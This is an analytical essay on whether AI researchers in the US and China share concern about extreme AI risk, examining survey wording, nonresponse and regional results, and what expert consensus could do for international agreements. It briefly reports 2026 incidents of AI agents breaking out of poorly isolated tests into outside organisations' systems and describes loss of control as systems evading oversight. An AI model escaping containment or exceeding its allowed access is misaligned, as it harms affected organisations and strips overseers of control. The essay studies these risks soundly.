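# AI Researchers' Concern About AI Risk Across Countries, and Whether Expert Consensus Can Support International Cooperation

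## The question and its terms

Scientists from countries that compete over artificial intelligence have signed the same warnings about it. In October 2023, researchers from the United States, China, Britain and elsewhere met in England and jointly called for policies to prevent what the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) calls "unacceptable risks from advanced AI". The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai and the heads of several Western safety groups, who all want governments to agree on things that AI must never do.

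Their governments are competing to build the systems that the warnings describe. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips, and President Trump says the country is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" (his preferred word for AI), according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay under human control, but Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes China's approach as "similarly competitive".

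The question is whether agreement among AI researchers can help governments agree. The answer depends on what the researchers agree about and how much governments would have to give up.

### What the warnings are about

Extreme risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or deaths on a comparable scale. This definition covers only the size of the harm. Most warnings cite misuse, loss of control, or both as possible causes.

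Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Most of it is far from extreme. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud and blackmail among the well-documented cases. An extreme case would be, for example, a small group making a pathogen with a model's help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

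Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks out of a test environment and into another company's servers. This is loss of control only if nobody can then shut it down. On their account, loss of control would require a system that can evade oversight and defeat countermeasures, tends to use that ability against people's wishes, and runs somewhere with enough access to do damage. They judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the required ability.

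Misuse and loss of control partly overlap. For example, someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes that under loss of control. Joint warnings often pair the two. In a 2024 letter that Fortune (2024) covered, scientists wrote that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity. A scientist could sign that statement out of concern about either risk, so readers can't tell from the signatures which risk each signatory fears.

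The word "safety" is even looser. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. One Chinese standard for generative AI told companies to watch for models able to deceive humans or copy themselves, and also listed content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. An American and a Chinese official who both endorse AI safety may therefore mean quite different things.

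### Why the United States and China matter most

AI made in one country can hurt people in another. A pathogen designed with AI can spread across borders. A criminal can attack a foreign hospital with a model that a company trained on another continent. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach foreign computers without anyone's help. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that in 2026 AI models compromised the systems of outside organisations, including several government websites. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature".

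Competition adds a subtler route, because one country's haste makes caution riskier for other countries even if its own systems never malfunction. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares AI development to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Everyone might be better off if all developers slowed down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

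The United States and China dominate this competition. The American developer Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories working on frontier AI. Anthropic wants America to stay ahead, so it is an interested party, but less biased evidence supports the same conclusion. Wasil and Durgin cite 2022 figures showing that 28 per cent of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26 per cent from China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and adds that it needs both Washington and Beijing on board. Other countries can convene talks, fund research and regulate their own markets, but a limit on the most powerful systems would do little if it left out either the United States or China.

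### Concern and consensus

Concern is a researcher's judgement that a harm from AI deserves serious attention. There are at least three ways to measure it, and they may give different results.

One way to measure concern is to ask researchers for a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

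Concern about a harm can also be judged by where it ranks among other worries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in a United Nations consultation on AI, governments ranked capacity-building first (roughly, helping countries acquire skills and equipment), while most other groups ranked safety first. Rankings matter because attention is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper also warns that regulators who overestimate control risks may neglect harms that are closer and easier to measure.

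One can also ask what researchers want done about the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reproduces an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Many people who think the danger is real would not sign the letter.

Wen, an invented researcher, works on speech recognition. She puts the chance of an extreme outcome from AI this century at 5 per cent. She ranks it sixth among the problems with AI, behind fraud and job losses, because those already hurt people and she has some idea what to do about them. She opposes a pause in AI development because she expects other countries would carry on. A pollster who counts everyone at 5 per cent or above will put Wen among the worried. One who counts only people's top worry will leave her out, and one who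 counts supporters of a pause will list her as an opponent.

Wen's views are consistent with each other. But if a hundred researchers in each country held these same views, and one team asked the Americans for probabilities while another asked the Chinese about a pause, the results would look like a deep national divide.

People can also give a risk high priority while thinking it very unlikely. Wasil and Durgin quote US Representative Beyer, who argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born.

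Expert consensus is broad agreement among qualified researchers on a specific claim, but people tend to cite a consensus without saying what the claim is. The claim may be about facts, the size of a risk, or the remedy, and agreement on one of these doesn't imply agreement on the others.

The break-ins of 2026 illustrate this. It is a factual question whether AI models got out of badly isolated tests and into other organisations' systems, and a separate question what that implies about future danger. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter about these incidents, attributing some of them to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Someone could accept every fact in the letter and conclude that the companies need better security, without becoming more worried about extinction.

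People who share a concern about AI risk can still disagree about what to do. For *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do America and China differ over AI risks?"), Olcott, Leahy and colleagues spoke to participants in unofficial talks before the summit of September 2026. The participants said both sides worried about very powerful systems slipping out of control. Then Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading American laboratories to slow down and Washington to preserve its lead by keeping advanced chips from China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose institute had taken part in the talks, said Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed because the essay made the room for cooperation look narrower than they had expected.

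The *International AI Safety Report* claims much less than the open letters do. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. It makes no policy recommendations, and it states that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Any consensus it reflects is mostly about the state of the evidence.

### What cooperation demands

"International cooperation" can mean anything from a shared glossary to a treaty with inspectors. It is most useful to sort these forms by what they require of a government.

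Shared vocabulary is the least demanding kind of agreement, since the parties only have to agree on what their words mean, but even here they can differ slightly. For example, in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House announced as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced as an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The difference is probably harmless, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI, but it would matter if an agreement had to specify which systems it covered.

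Incident notification means that one government tells another when an AI system has done something dangerous. The notifying government must first notice the incident, then admit to a rival that one of its own companies lost control of a system, which may reveal what the system can do. The September 2026 agreement provides for a channel for these notifications. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before a further summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the talks as alerts about serious incidents, exchange of good practice in testing, and keeping human judgement in control. He also insisted that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

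Common standards mean that governments have their developers test or contain systems in the same way. This takes companies time and money, and everyone has to accept the same criteria. The international network of AI institutes, which includes the American, British and EU bodies, had agreed on some principles for evaluating models by February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). It had not yet settled what information its members should share.

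Binding limits require a state to give up something it wants to build, and to believe that its rival has given it up too. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for an agreement of this kind, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, a procedure to lower the cap as better algorithms get more out of the same computers, and a commission to monitor compliance. Such agreements depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

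A promise can look like a binding limit but commit the parties to very little. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks, so there is no text to check either side's conduct against.

Measures that demand more of governments probably require scientific consensus on more questions. Scientists who agree only about facts can tell governments what should count as an incident. A treaty that stops a country from training its best model requires broader consensus, because the country's leaders would have to believe that the risk justifies the sacrifice and that the limit would reduce the risk.

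### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting expert consensus to help runs as follows:

1. Researchers in the countries that matter share a concern about extreme risk from AI.
2. Governments can recognise that concern as the considered view of experts, and not as the view of a lobby or a rival.
3. Shared expert belief changes what states will agree to.
4. The conditions under which it has done so in the past hold for AI.

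If all four are true, expert consensus can support cooperation on AI, meaning it can make agreements more likely or more demanding. If any of them is false, governments may still cooperate, but for other reasons, such as a scare or a trade deal.

The shared concern would be an illusion if surveys with comparable samples and identical questions found it common in one country and rare in the other, or if American and Chinese researchers were using the same words for different harms. Collections of quotations can't settle whether either is the case. Wasil and Durgin found experts in both countries who worried about runaway self-improvement and about systems that escape human control. But they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and did not try to characterise the debate about how likely those risks are. Such a search would find worried experts even if they were rare.

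Whether governments can recognise a warning as expert opinion depends partly on who gives it. Many of the loudest warnings come from people who sell AI. The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, cited an unnamed expert against Amodei's essay and called his motives primarily commercial, as Olcott and colleagues report. Similar suspicion exists outside China. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, advises readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that officials may also co-opt expertise, reframe it or blame it. However, when reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the American warnings of September 2026, its spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according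 to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The premise that governments can recognise expert opinion fails if officials in either capital keep treating such warnings as lobbying or a rival's strategy, even when they come from scientists with no commercial interest or from the officials' own scientists.

The claim that shared expert belief changes what states do is a claim about history. Political scientists have a theory of how this happens, based on what Peter Haas called epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The claim would be false if governments would have signed the same agreements without the scientists, for instance because the agreements no longer required much sacrifice. Timing alone is weak evidence that experts caused an agreement. The American and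 Chinese governments announced their dialogue in September 2026, within weeks of a burst of public alarm from AI researchers. September's alarm can't have been the origin of the idea, because China had said in May that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue.

The last premise fails if past agreements depended on something that AI lacks. If they worked only where each party could check on the other, for example, binding limits on AI would be out of reach until someone found a way to check what happens inside a data centre. Even wide agreement among scientists about the danger would not be enough, because a government that fully believed in the risk could still fear being the only one to stop. Being unable to check would matter much less for an incident channel, which needs only that each side be willing to report.

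## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Most of the figures people quote for how worried AI researchers are come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is probably the best evidence on whether concern about extreme risk extends beyond the people who sign open letters. But its best-known result, currently a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, depends a good deal on the wording of the question and on who replied.

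### Whom AI Impacts asks, and what

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so AI Impacts emails its survey to every author whose address it can find from the leading ones. This way, it doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted about 20,000. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that authors from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the bigger sample probably doesn't explain changes in the results.

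The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts sends reminders and pays respondents, typically about $50. Each person gets a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts put the same question in different words to comparable groups.

Two kinds of question address extreme risk. In the impact question, respondents suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the direct question, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covers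 only outcomes within 100 years, and another covers only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI.

Every respondent gets the impact question and one version of the direct question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that at least 95 per cent of respondents in 2023 answered each kind of question. Some readers thought that hardly anyone had answered a question about extinction, because only about a quarter of respondents saw the version with the time limit.

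The direct question covers more than extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents put on everybody dying and how much on people permanently losing power, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. The answers therefore measure something close to extreme risk as a whole, and headlines that report them as "the chance of extinction" are overstated.

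### What researchers answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in 2016 gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 per cent chance. The median on that question was still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, even though ChatGPT and two famous open letters about AI risk had appeared between the two surveys. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022.

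AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the direct question, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the fullest press account. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the median and mean in round numbers.

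| Round | Invited | Replied | Reply rate | Median, general direct question | Want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5 until more than half of them say 10 or above, and then it jumps. About 47 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance in 2023, pooling the three versions of the direct question, and 51 per cent did in 2024. That rise of four or five points was enough to double the median. The mean doesn't jump like this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts the 2023 mean for the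 general version at 16.2 per cent, and it rose only to 18.3 per cent in 2024.

For anyone looking for a consensus, the spread of answers matters more than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania points out that a quarter of the 2024 answers were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter were at or above 25 per cent. That range gives governments no common estimate of the risk to act on. But Hanania goes too far when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything, because most respondents reject the view that the chance is zero.

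Respondents agree more on one remedy. In 2024, 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. This doesn't seem to be specific to the ESPAI, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68 per cent in favour of more priority for safety in a separate survey of machine-learning researchers. However, AI Impacts defines safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI, so a respondent who worries only about deepfakes could say yes. Answers are also relative to current priorities, so if governments and companies doubled their spending on safety, a respondent who wanted it tripled would still give the same answer.

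Researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34 per cent chose faster progress, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower progress, according to Portfolio. (These figures add up to 97 per cent, slightly too low for rounding alone to explain.) Between 2023 and 2024, the share choosing "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent, but the total choosing any slowdown barely changed, from 35 to 34 per cent.

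This result is informative because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes a common reason to oppose a slowdown, which is that rivals would carry on. The answers therefore come close to measuring support for a slowdown that governments could arrange and everybody would keep to, and only about a third of respondents favored one.

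### Why 3 per cent and 51 per cent can both be right

A British-led survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict this. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk, a term that overlaps heavily with extreme risk. AI Impacts found that 51 per cent of its respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

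The two surveys measured different things. If Wen, the invented speech researcher, gave an extreme outcome a 10 per cent chance instead of 5, she would be among the 51 per cent, but she would not be among the 3 per cent as long as she still ranked it sixth among AI's problems. An open question also records only the first worry that comes to mind. If every researcher thought extreme risk was the second most important problem with AI, none would name it as the most important.

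AI Impacts' own results show the same pattern. The organisation also asks how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI making false information easier to spread, 77 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion, and about 70 per cent for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. The figures for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were 46 and 43 per cent. So the respondents who gave the alarming median also ranked loss of control well below false information such as deepfakes. Deepfakes already exist, which presumably raises concern about them. Grace and colleagues add that respondents may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which.

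In the 2023 round, AI Impacts also described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In the same round, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can think the public is worried about the wrong things, or for bad reasons, and still see a real chance of disaster.

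The two surveys' findings are compatible because AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of catastrophe, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their biggest worry. This difference matters to governments. A minister who hears that half of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may expect them to lobby for treaties about it, but most of them would probably rather talk about disinformation.

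### What the wording does

The wording of AI Impacts' survey questions can change the answers a lot, most clearly when the questions ask about dates. In 2024, respondents expected an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For every *occupation*, they gave 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts has found a gap of more than fifty years in every round of the survey and doesn't know what causes it.

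Answers to the questions about catastrophe are steadier, but they also depend on how the question is asked. The impact question asks respondents to assume that machines already outperform people at everything, which should, if anything, make catastrophe more likely. Yet in 2023 the mean answer for extremely bad outcomes was 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent on the general direct question. Respondents probably give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes.

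Also in 2023, the median answer was 10 per cent for the version about people's inability to control AI and 5 per cent for the general version. One person could not consistently give both answers, because the general version includes catastrophes from loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The groups also differed less than the medians suggest, since 51 per cent of those asked about control gave at least a 10 per cent chance, as did 47 per cent of those asked the general version.

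In a study separate from the ESPAI, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate extinction risks from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the other graduates. If AI researchers answer in a similar way, a 5 per cent estimate might only mean that they consider extinction unlikely but can't rule it out.

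AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give slightly higher numbers than the rest, whereas their numbers should be lower if reflection led people to tiny probabilities. This is fairly convincing evidence that the true figures are not a million times smaller, but less so that they are not two or three times smaller, which is about the size of the gap between the impact question and the direct question.

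Survey answers depend partly on how a question is worded, so the level of concern measured by any one question is only approximate. Comparisons between groups that saw the same wording are more reliable, because the wording shifts both groups' answers in roughly the same direction.

### The people who didn't reply

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 never answered. Across the three versions of the direct question it had 1,489 answers, and 51 per cent of those, or about 759 people, gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Nobody knows what the other 18,385 people invited think. The share of all 19,874 who would give at least a 10 per cent chance could be anywhere from just under 4 per cent, if none of those 18,385 would, to about 96 per cent, if all of them would. The survey can't narrow this range without an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

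AI Impacts dropped about 23 per cent of the people who replied because they had been invited by mistake. If the same proportion of those who didn't reply were also invited by mistake, the range is still roughly 5 to 95 per cent. The range is even wider for the British-led survey, which had a reply rate of 4 per cent according to AI Impacts. The share of invited researchers whose main worry is existential risk could be anything from about 0.1 to 96 per cent.

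The extreme cases are implausible, but a smaller difference in response rates could still make the result misleading. Suppose that only 25 per cent of the invited researchers would give a 10 per cent chance or more. To make up 51 per cent of the answers, they would have to be about three times as likely to reply as everyone else. An error this large is therefore plausible only if concern about AI could triple a researcher's willingness to fill in a survey.

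AI Impacts has several reasons to doubt it, mostly from the 2023 round. Most people who got the invitation had no way of knowing that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who opened it and looked at the questions, only around 15 per cent left without answering any, and 95 per cent of those who started got to the end. If questions about extinction annoyed sceptics enough to keep them away, you would expect more of them to quit on reaching those questions. AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84 per cent of it. These gaps are real but nowhere near threefold. The Asian-educated group also gave higher estimates of the risk, so in their case the bias makes the overall result look less worried than it should. (How answers vary by region is a large subject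 in itself.)

People whose main interest is AI risk may well be keener to take part in the AI Impacts survey, but they can't be the reason that the 2023 median on the direct question was 5 per cent. AI Impacts' best evidence for this comes from the respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent.

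This shows that enthusiasts didn't inflate the median, but not that sceptics took part. Researchers who have never thought much about smarter-than-human machines but will spend fifteen minutes answering questions about the future of AI may still differ from those who delete the email. A commenter called lilly made roughly this objection under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), arguing that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could say why. Only twelve did, which is too few to settle much. Two of them said that, among other things, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

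Comparisons with other surveys don't settle it either. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put a similar question about extremely bad outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. About 20 per cent replied, a higher rate than the ESPAI has had since 2022, and the median answer was 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the ESPAI. That would fit with low reply rates inflating concern, but the 2016 ESPAI also had a somewhat higher reply rate than the later rounds, and its median was 5 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different possibility, that surveys like these attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such researchers might expect powerful AI sooner and worry more about it, or they might expect it to go well.

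Critics suggest surveying a smaller random sample and paying people more, and AI Impacts accepts that it could pay some respondents much more than $50 and measure what difference that makes. Suppose it chose 500 researchers at random and persuaded 400 of them to answer. If 51 per cent of the 400 put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among all 500 would be between 41 and 61 per cent, whatever the other 100 thought. Such a survey would tell us far more about researchers' views than another 2,000 volunteers could, and it would be easier to repeat separately in the United States and China.

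This matters more now that the reply rate has dropped from 15 to 10 per cent. Most of AI Impacts' checks concern 2023, and they may not hold for a round in which people were a third less likely to reply. The sample also has a gap that more money would not fix. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' view that it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers are the ones who have seen the newest systems.

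AI Impacts also has links with the AI safety community, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2023 survey. Grace answers that much of the money goes to respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results to please a funder. There is no sign that she biased them, but an official who wants to dismiss the findings as the work of a lobby will easily find the connection.

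### What happens when worried people choose themselves

The ESPAI at least tries to reach everyone on a list. Results can be very different when people enter the sample because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of attendees at a discussion of the topic at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, and their median was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The researchers in the 2023 ESPAI had a median of 5 per cent on nearly the same question.

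Part of that gap comes from differences in how and when the question was asked. The Harvard organisers added a phrase about "unimpeded" development, offered bands instead of letting people enter a number, and asked more than two years later. But these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The simplest explanation is that people who go to an evening event about AI and human extinction tend to be worried about it already.

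In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, released video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and says that they aren't representative and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they don't measure how common such people are.

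### Forecasters, and a poll from October 2026

Expertise in AI doesn't make researchers good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by also surveying superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk.

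The AI experts' estimate is closer to the ESPAI's than it first appears, because this question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100. The superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimate was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Their record is on events that resolve within a few years, so it is unclear how far it supports their estimate of extinction risk this century. Still, the gap should make a government hesitate to treat researchers' probabilities as the only expert view.

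The Institute returned to the subject in late spring 2026, asking about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives "nobody knows" as the best answer to whether AI will kill us all. Its second-best answer is "probably not", though it describes the odds as still worryingly high. The Institute's threshold is much lower than extinction but far higher than that of some expert studies, such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Anyone comparing such percentages needs to check which outcome each one refers to.

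The Institute has made a wording mistake too. It asked members of its standing expert panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, how many of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent of the panel. The Institute's report at first presented this as if experts thought there was a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed out the mistake, the Institute corrected the text, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two claims can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero, not 23 per cent.

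The ESPAI's published answers all predate the AI break-ins of 2026, but one poll was taken afterwards. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40 per cent wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, and more than half wanted them either to slow it down or to stop it altogether, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in what people might do with AI.

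The break-ins may have changed researchers' minds, but comparing the Cybernews poll's "more than half" with the 34 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2024 can't show that they did. With 103 respondents, a result of 40 per cent could easily be off by nine or ten points even if Cybernews had picked them at random. Respondents needed only to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, so they aren't comparable with researchers who had published at six leading venues. The questions also differed, as Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make people most optimistic. To find out how the incidents affected researchers' opinions, AI Impacts would have to put its old questions to a new sample.

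## How researchers' concern differs between countries

There is little evidence on whether AI researchers in different countries worry about the same things. Settling this would require putting identical questions to comparable samples of researchers working in China and the United States. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, Finke (2026) lists a survey of American and Chinese experts as future work. Finke expects such a survey would currently get "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but might also reveal unexpected agreement across borders.

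In the meantime, people who write about agreements have to assume an answer. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign a limit on AI would see the risk as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because leading AI figures from both countries have signed a statement to that effect. But the signatures don't show how many people would have refused to sign.

The available evidence is mainly one international survey broken down by where respondents studied, a few interviews, a collection of public statements and a survey of students. None directly compares researchers in the two countries.

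### What the ESPAI found by region

The best figures come from the 2023 round of the ESPAI, in which Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by the region where they took their first degree. When asked directly about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, those who had studied in Asia gave a median answer of 10 per cent, and those who had studied in North America or Europe gave 5 per cent. On the impact question, where respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, all groups had a median of 5 per cent for "extremely bad".

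| First degree in | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

Largely the same people answered both kinds of question. The Asian-educated group gave a higher figure for catastrophe than everyone else on one question but the same figure on the other, where they were also slightly more hopeful. A journalist could therefore use the last column to report that Asian researchers are twice as worried as American ones, or the first column to report that they are more optimistic.

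The doubled median on the direct question may well exaggerate the difference. As the 2024 round showed, a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few people change their answers. If 51 per cent of the Asian-educated group and 45 per cent of the others had answered 10 per cent or more, the medians could have come out as they did. The real gap between those shares could also be much bigger than six points, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

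Expectations about timing may explain part of the pattern. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues found that in all three rounds up to 2023, this group expected it significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. Respondents answer the impact question on the assumption that such machines exist, whether or not they expect them to be built. The direct question doesn't include that assumption, so two groups equally afraid of the machines could answer it differently if one is surer that they will be built. This is a guess, and two of the three versions of the direct question set no deadline, so an 11-year difference in timing shouldn't matter much by itself.

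Grace and colleagues treat the similarity of answers across regions as part of the "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a non-trivial risk. This seems right for the people who replied. No regional median is close to zero, which counts against the idea that only Americans and Europeans take extreme risk seriously. These figures date from October 2023, and AI Impacts gives no regional figures in its announcement of the 2024 round.

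### What a first degree can and can't show

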